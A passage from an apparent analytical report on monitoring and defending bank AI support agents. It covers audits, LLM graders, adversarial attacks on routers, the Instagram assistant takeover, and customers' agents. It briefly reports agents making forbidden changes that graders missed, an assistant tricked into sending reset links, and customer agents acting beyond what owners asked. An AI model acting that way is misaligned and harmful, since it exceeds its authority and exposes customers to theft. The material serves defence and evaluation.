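To estimate total fraud, the bank has to weight each case it finds by one divided by its chance of selection, because it deliberately sampled more heavily where fraud is more common. A request near the threshold had a 700 in 20,000 chance of selection, so it represents about 28.6 requests, while one from the safer group represents 267. If the audit finds six frauds near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 6 × 28.6, or about 171.

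Pinterest draws a sample this way every day. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight equal to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even those the risk model scores as harmless. A bank could replace the number of views with the amount of money at stake.

The gain depends on how well the agent ranks risk. If thieves have found a method that the agent considers safe, their requests will be among the 80,000, of which the bank now checks only 300. If it finds no fraud in those 300, the fraud rate in the group could still be 1%, or 800 frauds. A random audit would have checked about 800 requests from that group, and finding no fraud in them would have ruled out more than about 300 frauds. The bank therefore gets a better estimate of the kinds of fraud it expects but is less able to detect other kinds.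 Alternating the two kinds of audit is one way to manage this.

### Letting chance decide a few cases

An audit of handled cases can't show what would have happened to the requests that the bank stopped. Manapat describes Stripe's solution, which is to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and see which are fraudulent. In an invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. With another 10,000 frauds below the threshold, a policy of blocking every payment above it has a recall of 80,000/90,000, or 89%, and a precision of 80%.

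Letting through 5% of payments at every score wastes money, because those with the highest scores are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting many through just above the threshold, fewer at higher scores and almost none at the top, then weighting each payment according to its probability of being let through. The company can also use the weighted data to estimate how a different threshold would have performed, without trying it on every customer.

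In the running case, the cost of learning this depends on how far the bank departs from its threshold. Acting on a $2,000 request with a 1.3% risk costs $3.56 more than escalating it. Acting on one with a 20% risk costs about $342 more, and the victim may bear part of that. The bank could therefore randomise only between estimated risks of 0.9% and 1.3%, cap the sums involved and exclude customers it knows to be vulnerable. If it decided by coin flip whether to escalate each request in this band, the expected cost would be about $9,000 per 10,000 requests. It could then compare fraud, delays and review time in two groups that differ only by chance, and learn whether its threshold is too high or too low.

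For payments that look much riskier, the bank can keep the money on hold and investigate a random sample, as suggested earlier for blocked payments.

Randomising also avoids bias from unrecorded information, which statistical adjustment can't remove. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with human decision-makers who see more than the records contain. A bank reviewer may block a payment because the caller hesitated over a date of birth. The released payments then differ from the blocked ones in ways the records don't show, so weighting the released payments to resemble the blocked ones won't make them comparable. If the bank draws the sample at random before the reviewer sees the case, and keeps to the draw, it knows each case's exact probability of being sampled.

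### Automated graders of transcripts

A language model can read many more conversations than an audit team can. At Pinterest, labeling sampled items with one took about a fifteenth as long and cost less than a tenth as much as human review alone.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into a short grading program. The program sends narrow questions, called predicates, to a cheap model and combines the answers in ordinary code. One example program grades escalation with two predicates. "Warranted" is true if the customer raised the same unresolved request at least three times, which the model judges from the whole conversation. "Escalated" is true if the agent's last reply connected the customer with a person, which the model judges from that reply alone. The agent's decision counts as correct if the two answers match.

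The researchers tested such programs on 286 human-labelled dialogues, split almost equally among the four outcomes. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human label.

| Model | Whole policy in one prompt | Program of predicates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% |

GPT-5.5, a larger model, reached 89% with the whole policy and extended reasoning. The main obstacle to using these programs in fraud cases is the definition of "warranted", since the thief in the running case asks once and gets what they want. A bank would have to write its own test, such as whether the customer changed the contact details and added a payee without confirmation through the old details. Software could check most of this from the logs.

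Even a grader with 95% accuracy gives misleading totals when mistakes are rare. Suppose the agent mishandles 2% of conversations, and the grader is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It will flag 1.9% of conversations correctly and 4.9% wrongly, for a measured error rate of 6.8%. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction, in which *r* is the share of real violations that the grader flags and *f* is the share of acceptable cases that it flags wrongly:

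true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here the correction gives (0.068 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 2%. It adjusts the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong, and when violations are very rare, a small error in *f* greatly distorts the result. If 0.1% of cases are violations, an *f* of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates grading criteria automatically. It writes candidate rubrics, scores examples with them and keeps the ones that best predict human feedback. For a simulated airline's agent, it produced a rubric that grades escalation on five levels. But the researchers fitted the airline rubrics to the benchmark's own scores on 25 tasks, with no human ratings of escalation. On five other tasks, such as travel planning and product descriptions, the system's rank correlation with human judgments (Kendall's tau) was between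 0.15 and 0.38 with the better of two models. Ignoring ties, the grader and the human would put a random pair of outputs in the same order 57% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be enough to help improve a prompt, but it is too weak for deciding whether an agent mishandled a particular customer.

### Checking the graders

A grader can be consistent without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* tested a common kind of grader, GPT-4.1-mini reading a transcript, on 2,160 simulated airline and shop conversations. The grader gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database only 56% of the time. Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. After weighting this sample to represent the full set, in 40% of cases the grader passed a conversation that the people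 had failed, and in 2% it failed one that they had passed.

The graders' worst misses were on the agent's most serious errors. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking when it should have refused. The table compares several graders on these 11 conversations and on the 55 that people judged correct in every respect.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
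|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Log check without a model | 0 | 2 |

The log check compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. It can't detect when the agent made a required change incorrectly, and someone must specify in advance when a change is allowed. A bank can do that for firm rules, such as never paying a new payee on the day of an email change without a confirmed call. The bank still needs audits for requests whose handling depends on an estimated risk.

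Like the benchmarks discussed earlier, graders reflect their designers' view of what a transfer means. One grading prompt in *UniACE* (2026) counts a transfer to a person as rejecting the customer. *XYEval* treats it as surrender when an airline's agent transfers a customer who demands a supervisor over a refund that the policy forbids. More precise instructions help, but not always enough. Even with instructions that locked SIM cards require a human, the grader in *MM-tau-p²* gave inconsistent verdicts on three such cases.

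A bank should therefore check its grader's labels against people's before relying on it, and report the two kinds of error separately. A random sample of conversations may contain too few serious mistakes for this test, in which case the bank can add more and weight the results to correct for the extra ones. Dobi and colleagues compare their model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Meta sometimes has two people label an item and a third decide when they disagree.

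Agreement between the human reviewers also needs to be measured. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of conversations, and in 74% after they had discussed the criteria. If a bank's specialists disagree this often, the bank can't learn much about the grader's accuracy by comparing its grades with their judgments.

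The grader must also see the whole case. The same paper tested an automatic checker that reviewed actions before the agent took them. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message, to save space. In one conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the checker rejected a legitimate change five times and ended the conversation. Changing the underlying model also calls for a new test, because Ryan and colleagues found that rubrics built with one model worked less well with another.

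### Differences between groups, and alarms for drift

Good average calibration can hide errors in particular groups. The bank can find these errors by plotting estimated risk against the observed fraud rate separately for each customer group and type of request. Suppose that among requests with an estimated risk of 1%, the true fraud rate is 0.5% for younger customers and 2% for older ones, who make a third of these requests. The combined rate is 1%, so a plot for all customers would show no error at that risk level, even though the agent is acting on older customers' requests that it should escalate.

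Selective labels affect these plots too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure differences between groups only among accepted people, because this leaves out everyone the system turned away. The bank can compare escalation rates between groups immediately, since this requires no outcomes, but it needs the weighted audits to compare rates of missed fraud and wrongful refusal. Dividing an audit of 1,000 cases among ten groups leaves 100 each, and finding no fraud in 100 cases is still consistent with a fraud rate of 3%. The bank will have to pool several months of audits or sample small groups more heavily.

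Audits are also slow to reveal drift, which happens when customers, thieves or the agent change in ways that make old estimates wrong. If 0.2% of handled requests are fraudulent, a weekly audit of 1,000 finds two frauds on average. If the rate doubles, the average rises to four, but an audit would find four or more in one week out of seven even if the rate hadn't changed.

Faster signals, such as the daily number of escalations, can prompt the bank to investigate earlier. An agent that normally escalates 500 of 10,000 daily requests will rarely escalate fewer than 435 or more than 565 by chance, although the bank should allow for paydays and weekends. A jump might come from a wave of stolen passwords or from a software update that shifted the risk scores. A drop could mean that thieves have learned to stay under the threshold. The bank can also watch the mix of requests, the spread of estimated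 risks and the share of escalations that reviewers confirm as fraud.

Someone then has to check whether the change is real. Pinterest alerts a named person when a weekly shift exceeds a preset size. The team relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the measured rate to experts, because a grader's errors mostly push that rate up when violations are rare. A bank that follows this procedure can hold more of the doubtful payments while it investigates.

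### Retraining on the agent's own choices

When the bank retrains its fraud model, the new data reflect what the old model allowed. Manapat describes a fraud model built a year after its predecessor went live, with the same method and the same amount of data, that performed much worse. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributes the drop mainly to the first model having blocked many of the frauds that the second needed to learn from. Stripe's remedy was to train on the randomly released payments as well, giving a payment with a 5% chance of release a weight of 20.

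Without such a correction, a model can become more confident in a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that can easily be adapted to lending. Every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. Retraining on all applicants would remove the preference for that type. Retraining only on accepted applicants strengthens it to the maximum, because they all repaid and the data include no one the model rejected. A bank's agent could similarly keep blocking an honest group of customers, such as people who have just moved abroad, and never collect the evidence that would clear them.

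Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against the worst plausible outcome for each unseen case, within limits the company must supply. In a lending simulation, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. The method depends on the quality of those limits, because a bank that knows nothing about the people it refuses can't rule out any outcome for them.

Investigators can cause the same problem by always choosing the most suspicious cases. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that updates its fraud model after each investigation. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, the model could fail to learn the true pattern, no matter how many claims it was trained on. Drawing claims at random, with chances proportional to predicted risk, appeared to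 fix this. The insurer still investigated mostly suspicious claims, but occasionally examined one that the model had rated low-risk.

### Paying for each chat that avoids a person

Some vendors charge for each conversation that their agent resolves without a person. At $1 per conversation, Agent A's 500 escalations would cost its vendor $500 in fees and save the bank about $135,000. The vendor earns most if the agent never escalates, while the bank bears the resulting fraud losses. Like the reward for completing cases alone, discussed earlier, this pricing also encourages a loose definition of "resolved". These incentives don't prove that any vendor acts on them, and a vendor that lets thieves through may lose the contract.

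The same pressure exists inside a company when a manager's bonus depends on the share of chats closed without staff. Paying for each escalation would instead encourage handing over easy cases. A flat fee per conversation removes both incentives, though it gives the vendor less reason to make the agent more capable.

A bank that prefers to pay its vendor for results can pay the same fee for a resolved chat and a warranted escalation. It can take the fee back if the customer returns with the same problem or reports a fraud within 60 days. The bank's own staff should draw the audit sample and decide which escalations were warranted. If the bank relies on the vendor's grader for that decision, the vendor can raise its income by adjusting the grader's prompt.

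## How attackers exploit escalation rules, and the defences

The thresholds so far assume that thieves keep behaving as they did in the past. In practice, thieves learn how a bank's agent responds and change their requests. An attacker who exploits an escalation rule usually has one of three aims:

- **Avoid review**, by making the request look routine.
- **Overload the reviewers**, so that they reach the important case late or examine it carelessly.
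- **Reach a person** who is easier to deceive than the agent.

A bank can't counter all three attacks by moving its escalation threshold. Lowering the threshold makes review harder to avoid, but makes it easier for attackers to fill the queue or reach a person.

An attacker can overload a busy team with a few extra cases. In the earlier queue example, four more an hour raised the average wait from 8 minutes to 56. Escalating fewer routine cases helps, but in Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, it only meant that an attacker had to send more harmless requests before a harmful one slipped through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overload can begin long before any visible failure. A bank should therefore watch the length and make-up of its queue as closely as its fraud losses.

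### When the person is easier to deceive

Some attackers deliberately seek out a person, according to a joint advisory from police and cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). It describes Scattered Spider, a criminal group that targets large companies and their help desks. Its members pose as employees and persuade staff to reset passwords and move an employee's second login factor to a device the group controls. They often call several times, at first to learn what the help desk requires.

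The advisory concerns employees' accounts, not bank customers, but it shows that escalation is not safe in itself. If a bank's agent has no tool for replacing a second login factor, a thief who asks for a replacement gets nothing. Suppose the agent instead escalates the request to a reviewer who can replace the factor, and thieves deceive that reviewer one time in ten. Each attempt to steal $2,000 then causes an average loss of $200. Reviewers should be free to weigh the evidence but unable to waive proof of identity that the agent would have had to obtain.

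Even calling the customer's old phone number, as in earlier examples, can fail because the group has persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers. The agencies recommend authentication that resists phishing, such as a hardware security key, which gives the owner no code to read out to a caller.

### The Meta incident

In spring 2026, attackers used an AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, attributes the takeovers to a bug. The assistant helped people who were locked out of their accounts, and could have a password reset link emailed to them. The system should have rejected any address that didn't belong to the account, but the bug caused it to send the link to whatever address the person gave. Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe, because the new password alone did not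 open them.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225. They date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The total may be too high, since Meta told Nebraska that its count for the state was an upper bound and that some account owners may have reset their own passwords. Meta disabled the assistant on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users verify their identity again.

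Accounts of the incident differ on whether the AI was at fault. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that hackers tricked the chatbot simply by asking it. Meta maintains that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blames the bug on "a separate code path". On either account, the main failure was that the assistant's permissions let it send a reset link to a stranger, which better calibration would not have changed. Ordinary software can check exactly whether an email address matches the one on file, so the assistant's beliefs about the customer should not have affected the result. Escalating the requests might not have helped either, if the reviewers had used the same faulty reset system.

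Better judgement could still have limited the damage. A request to send a recovery link to an unfamiliar address is a warning sign, and an assistant that escalated some of these requests might have alerted staff sooner. A random audit might also have done so. If the takeovers were spread evenly, there were about 460 a day, and an audit of 1% of all resets would have included four or five of them a day on average. An auditor who compared the two email addresses would probably have found the bug within a day or two.

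### How thieves respond to a threshold

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged change their behaviour to get a better result. In the simplest model, each person knows the rule and changes whatever it measures if a favourable decision is worth more to them than the effort or money the change requires.

In the running case, a thief gets $2,000 if the agent handles the request, but an average of $200 if it goes to a reviewer, because only one in ten of those attempts succeeds. Making the request look routine is therefore worth up to $1,800 to the thief. A threshold fitted to past fraud doesn't reflect this incentive, because the thieves in the data had not yet adapted to the threshold.

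Agent A from the earlier example escalated 80 of 100 thieves. If half of those 80 learned to look routine, the agent would let through 60 thieves instead of 20 and still escalate the same 420 honest customers. Its saving compared with never escalating would fall from about $135,000 to about $63,000. Retraining on the new frauds would help until thieves adapted again.

Some attackers work hard to learn about defences. According to the advisory on Scattered Spider, its members frequently join the calls where a victim's security team discusses the break-in, probably to find out how the team is hunting them.

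A bank can plan for this by assessing how hard each signal would be for a thief to fake. A friendly tone and a plausible reason for the payment are very easy to fake, so they should hardly lower the estimated risk. Years of logins from the same device are harder to imitate. Demanding more of an easily faked signal can backfire. If the agent trusted only customers who gave a detailed reason, thieves would supply one, and honest customers who didn't know the rule would go to a reviewer.

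### The audit rate at which an attempt stops paying

A thief who has learned to look routine can still be caught if the bank reviews some routine requests at random. These audits have to take place before the payment, unlike those that measure past mistakes. Game theorists call this contest an inspection game. Let *G* be the thief's gain from a successful attempt, *k* the cost of making it, and *F* the further loss if the bank catches the thief, such as a frozen account that the thief needed for receiving money. If the bank audits a share *a* of requests and reviewers detect a share *D* of the frauds they see, the thief's average profit is:

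(1 − aD)G − aDF − k

This falls to zero when the audit rate is:

a* = (G − k) / (D(G + F))

In the table, an attempt costs $100 and reviewers detect 90% of frauds. The other amounts are also invented.

| Thief's gain | Further loss if caught | Audit rate at which attempts stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 | None: attempts pay even if the bank audits everything |
| $2,000 | $500 | 84% |
| $2,000 | $5,000 | 30% |
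| $200 | $500 | 16% |

Random audits alone are a weak deterrent against a thief who has little to lose. They work better if one detection exposes other accounts. For example, if catching one thief lets the bank freeze a receiving account used for many other thefts, the thief's loss might rise from $500 to $5,000, and the necessary audit rate would fall from 84% to 30%. Reducing the possible gain is even more effective. If new payees could receive no more than $100 on the first day, an attempt would never make a profit at these prices.

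Audits that catch too little fraud to cover their cost can still be worthwhile if they deter enough of it. At $20 per audit, auditing 30% of requests costs about $6 per honest request. If this deterred every $2,000 theft, it would be worthwhile once fraud exceeded 0.3% of these requests. If the bank counted only the frauds its audits caught, the threshold would be 1.1%. Agent A lets through fraud at a rate of 0.21%, so these audits would cost more than they saved. They would also require about 3,000 reviews per 10,000 requests, six times as many as Agent A escalates, so a bank could audit only a small class of requests at this rate, such as large first payments.

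If the audits deter thieves, they find nothing, and a manager may conclude that they are a waste of time. Thieves would return soon after the bank stopped the audits. The bank should therefore commit to an audit rate in advance and not cut it just because the results are clean. The model also assumes that thieves know the rate and care about their average profit. Careless thieves, and those who have never heard of the audits, will try anyway.

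### How much of the rule to disclose

An honest customer whose payment is on hold deserves to know why, partly because the customer may be able to correct a mistake. But a full explanation can teach a thief what to change. The risk depends on the kind of rule:

- **Rules that require proof** can be public. A thief who knows that the bank requires a security key still doesn't have the key, while honest customers can set one up in advance.
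- **Rules that rely on signals that are cheap to fake** lose their value when thieves learn them. The bank should keep the exact cut-offs and weights private.
- **Random audits** can be public, as long as nobody can predict which requests the bank will choose. Thieves who don't know about an audit can't be deterred by it.

Keeping escalation rules secret is a poor substitute for requiring proof, because attackers can learn the rules. The members of Scattered Spider, for example, began by learning the help desk's procedure. A bank should assume that determined thieves know its rules in outline and check whether the rules would still work.

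Repeated explanations can also reveal a threshold the bank has never published. If the agent told each customer that a payment was slightly too large, a thief could find the limit by trying different amounts. The bank can instead give the same explanation for a whole class of cases, such as "we need to confirm this payment because your contact details changed recently", and say what the customer can do next. Staff can give more detail once the account owner has proved their identity. The bank can also send the explanation to the contact details on file before the change, where a thief is less likely to see it.

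### Attacks on the choice of reviewer

Attackers can also exploit systems that learn which reviewer should receive a case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attackers who manipulate the router, the separately trained part of the system that assigns cases, by making small changes to an input.

An attacker can try to move a case away from whoever would decide it best (an *untargeted* attack) or to send it to a particular decision-maker, such as a weak reviewer (a *targeted* attack). The paper also considers an attacker whose partner earns a fee for each case and so profits from extra work whether or not the decisions are right. A bank that pays outside reviewers per case would be similarly exposed.

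The proposed defence is a training method called SARD. For each training case and each possible destination, it looks for the permitted change to the input that most shifts the differences between the router's scores. It then adds a penalty proportional to that shift to the ordinary training loss, so the router learns to keep those differences steady when the input changes slightly.

The researchers tested SARD on photographs from 100 categories, with three simulated experts. One expert was weak, and the attacker knew it. The table shows how often the whole system was right.

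| | Ordinary router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack targeted at the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD lowers accuracy on ordinary cases by 5.8 percentage points. If all errors were equally bad, it would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of cases were untargeted attacks, or about 10% were attacks aimed at the weak expert. Few banks face attacks that common, but a missed fraud costs far more than a needless review, so SARD is worth using at lower attack rates. The loss of accuracy also varies by task. In predicting house prices, SARD was as accurate as the ordinary router when there was no attack. Under attack, its error rose from 0.17 to at most 0.18, while the ordinary router's rose to as much as 0.41.

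SARD has a consistency guarantee of the kind described earlier, for the router's loss under the worst permitted change. The guarantee covers only changes below a fixed size and assumes that they don't affect the experts' answers. It doesn't ensure any particular accuracy, and it doesn't help if a thief reaches the right reviewer and deceives them.

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, extended the work to systems that train the model and the router together, where an attack can change the answer as well as the routing. On photographs from ten categories, their defence raised accuracy under targeted attack from 19.8% to 68.7%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 82.7% to 75.6%. On images of skin conditions, it raised accuracy under targeted attack from 27.1% to 80.7% and lowered accuracy without an attack by only 1.6 points.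 The method searches for a separate change to the input for every possible answer and expert, so with ten answers, three experts and ten search steps for each, it needs 131 times as much computation as ordinary training.

These results apply more directly to images than to a bank's chats. A slight change to every pixel leaves a photograph looking the same, but a thief can rewrite an entire message. The bank could still use the idea for a router that relies on numerical records, if it based the permitted changes on what a thief can control, such as the amount of a payment but not the age of the account.

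### What each defence stops, and what it costs

Most of the practical defences work outside the language model. The table compares them using the prices from the running case and the assumption that thieves send 1% of 10,000 requests.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions enforced outside the model | Actions without the required proof, even if the agent or reviewer is deceived | Thieves who have the proof, and owners coached by scammers | Slow recovery for people who have lost both phone and email |
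| Identity checks | About 60 of 100 thieves | Stolen codes and coached owners | About 495 of 9,900 fail the check |
| Limits per account | Large losses from one account | Small thefts from many accounts | Large payments to new payees have to wait |
| Limits across linked accounts | Repeated small thefts and floods of requests | Accounts with no visible link | Delays for people with innocent links |
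| Random audits before payment | Certainty of avoiding review | Thieves with little to lose, and frauds that reviewers can't recognise | $20 for each honest request audited |
| Separate queues | A flood in one queue delaying the others | Delays within the flooded queue | Longer waits on ordinary days |

**Permissions enforced outside the model** should come first, because the other defences can't make up for their absence. The service that changes an email address or sends money should check for the required proof itself and refuse the agent's call if the proof is missing. These checks also need testing, since the bug in the Meta incident was in the software around the assistant. A bank can test them by having the agent request forbidden actions and confirming that every request fails, whatever the agent has written.

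Limits have to cover linked accounts as a group because a thief with 50 stolen accounts could take $200 from each, or $10,000 in total. The bank might link accounts that use the same device or pay the same person. But families share devices, and a hundred tenants may pay the same landlord, so the bank should look more closely at linked accounts before blocking anyone.

Limits on the number of requests also protect the reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* shows why they can work better than extra staff when requests grow at a compound rate. If requests double each year, doubling the team delays the point when it reaches capacity by only one year, while halving the growth rate doubles the time until then. An honest customer who asks for help several times may reach the limit, so the bank should merge repeated requests about the same problem instead of refusing them.

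Separate queues could keep a flood of password requests from delaying reviews of held payments, but they waste capacity because a free reviewer on one team can't help the other. In the earlier example, customers waited an average of 2.5 minutes when ten reviewers shared 40 cases an hour. With two teams of five, each handling 20 cases an hour, they would wait nearly 7 minutes. A bank could run a shared queue on ordinary days and split it only when one kind of request rises sharply.

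### When the customer sends an AI agent

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major US banks had found AI agents from other companies operating inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had contacted call centres, and some appeared to take actions the customer hadn't asked for. Many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had directed an agent's activity.

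When an AI agent acts for the account owner, it is harder for the bank to tell an honest customer from a thief. The owner may have authorised the agent but not the payment. A second factor doesn't prove that the owner approved the payment if the agent can read the owner's messages and enter the code. For a high-risk payment, the bank needs the owner to approve the payee and amount through a channel that the agent doesn't control.

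Customers' use of AI agents also weakens existing fraud signals. Suppose activity that looks automated appears in 40% of thefts and 2% of honest sessions. This signal multiplies the odds of fraud by 20, raising a request's risk from 0.5% to about 9%. If one honest customer in ten starts using an agent, the signal will appear in about 12% of honest sessions and raise the same request's risk to only 1.7%. A bank that kept its old rule would send its reviewers nearly 1,200 of every 10,000 honest sessions instead of 200, flooding them even without an attack.

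Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, according to Mills's sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Morgan Stanley told Mills it had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Blocking protects customers who have given an agent more power than they realise, but it stops agents that are doing what their owners want. It may encourage some customers to disguise their agents, which would make the fraud signals even less reliable.

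Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it. This lets an agent see an account but not move money, as budgeting apps already do. A bank could go further by giving each approved agent its own login, with a spending limit and a list of permitted payees. The bank could then tell when an agent was acting, and the customer could withdraw the agent's access without changing a password. However, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that many customers hand over their own username and password, which gives the agent the same access as the customer.
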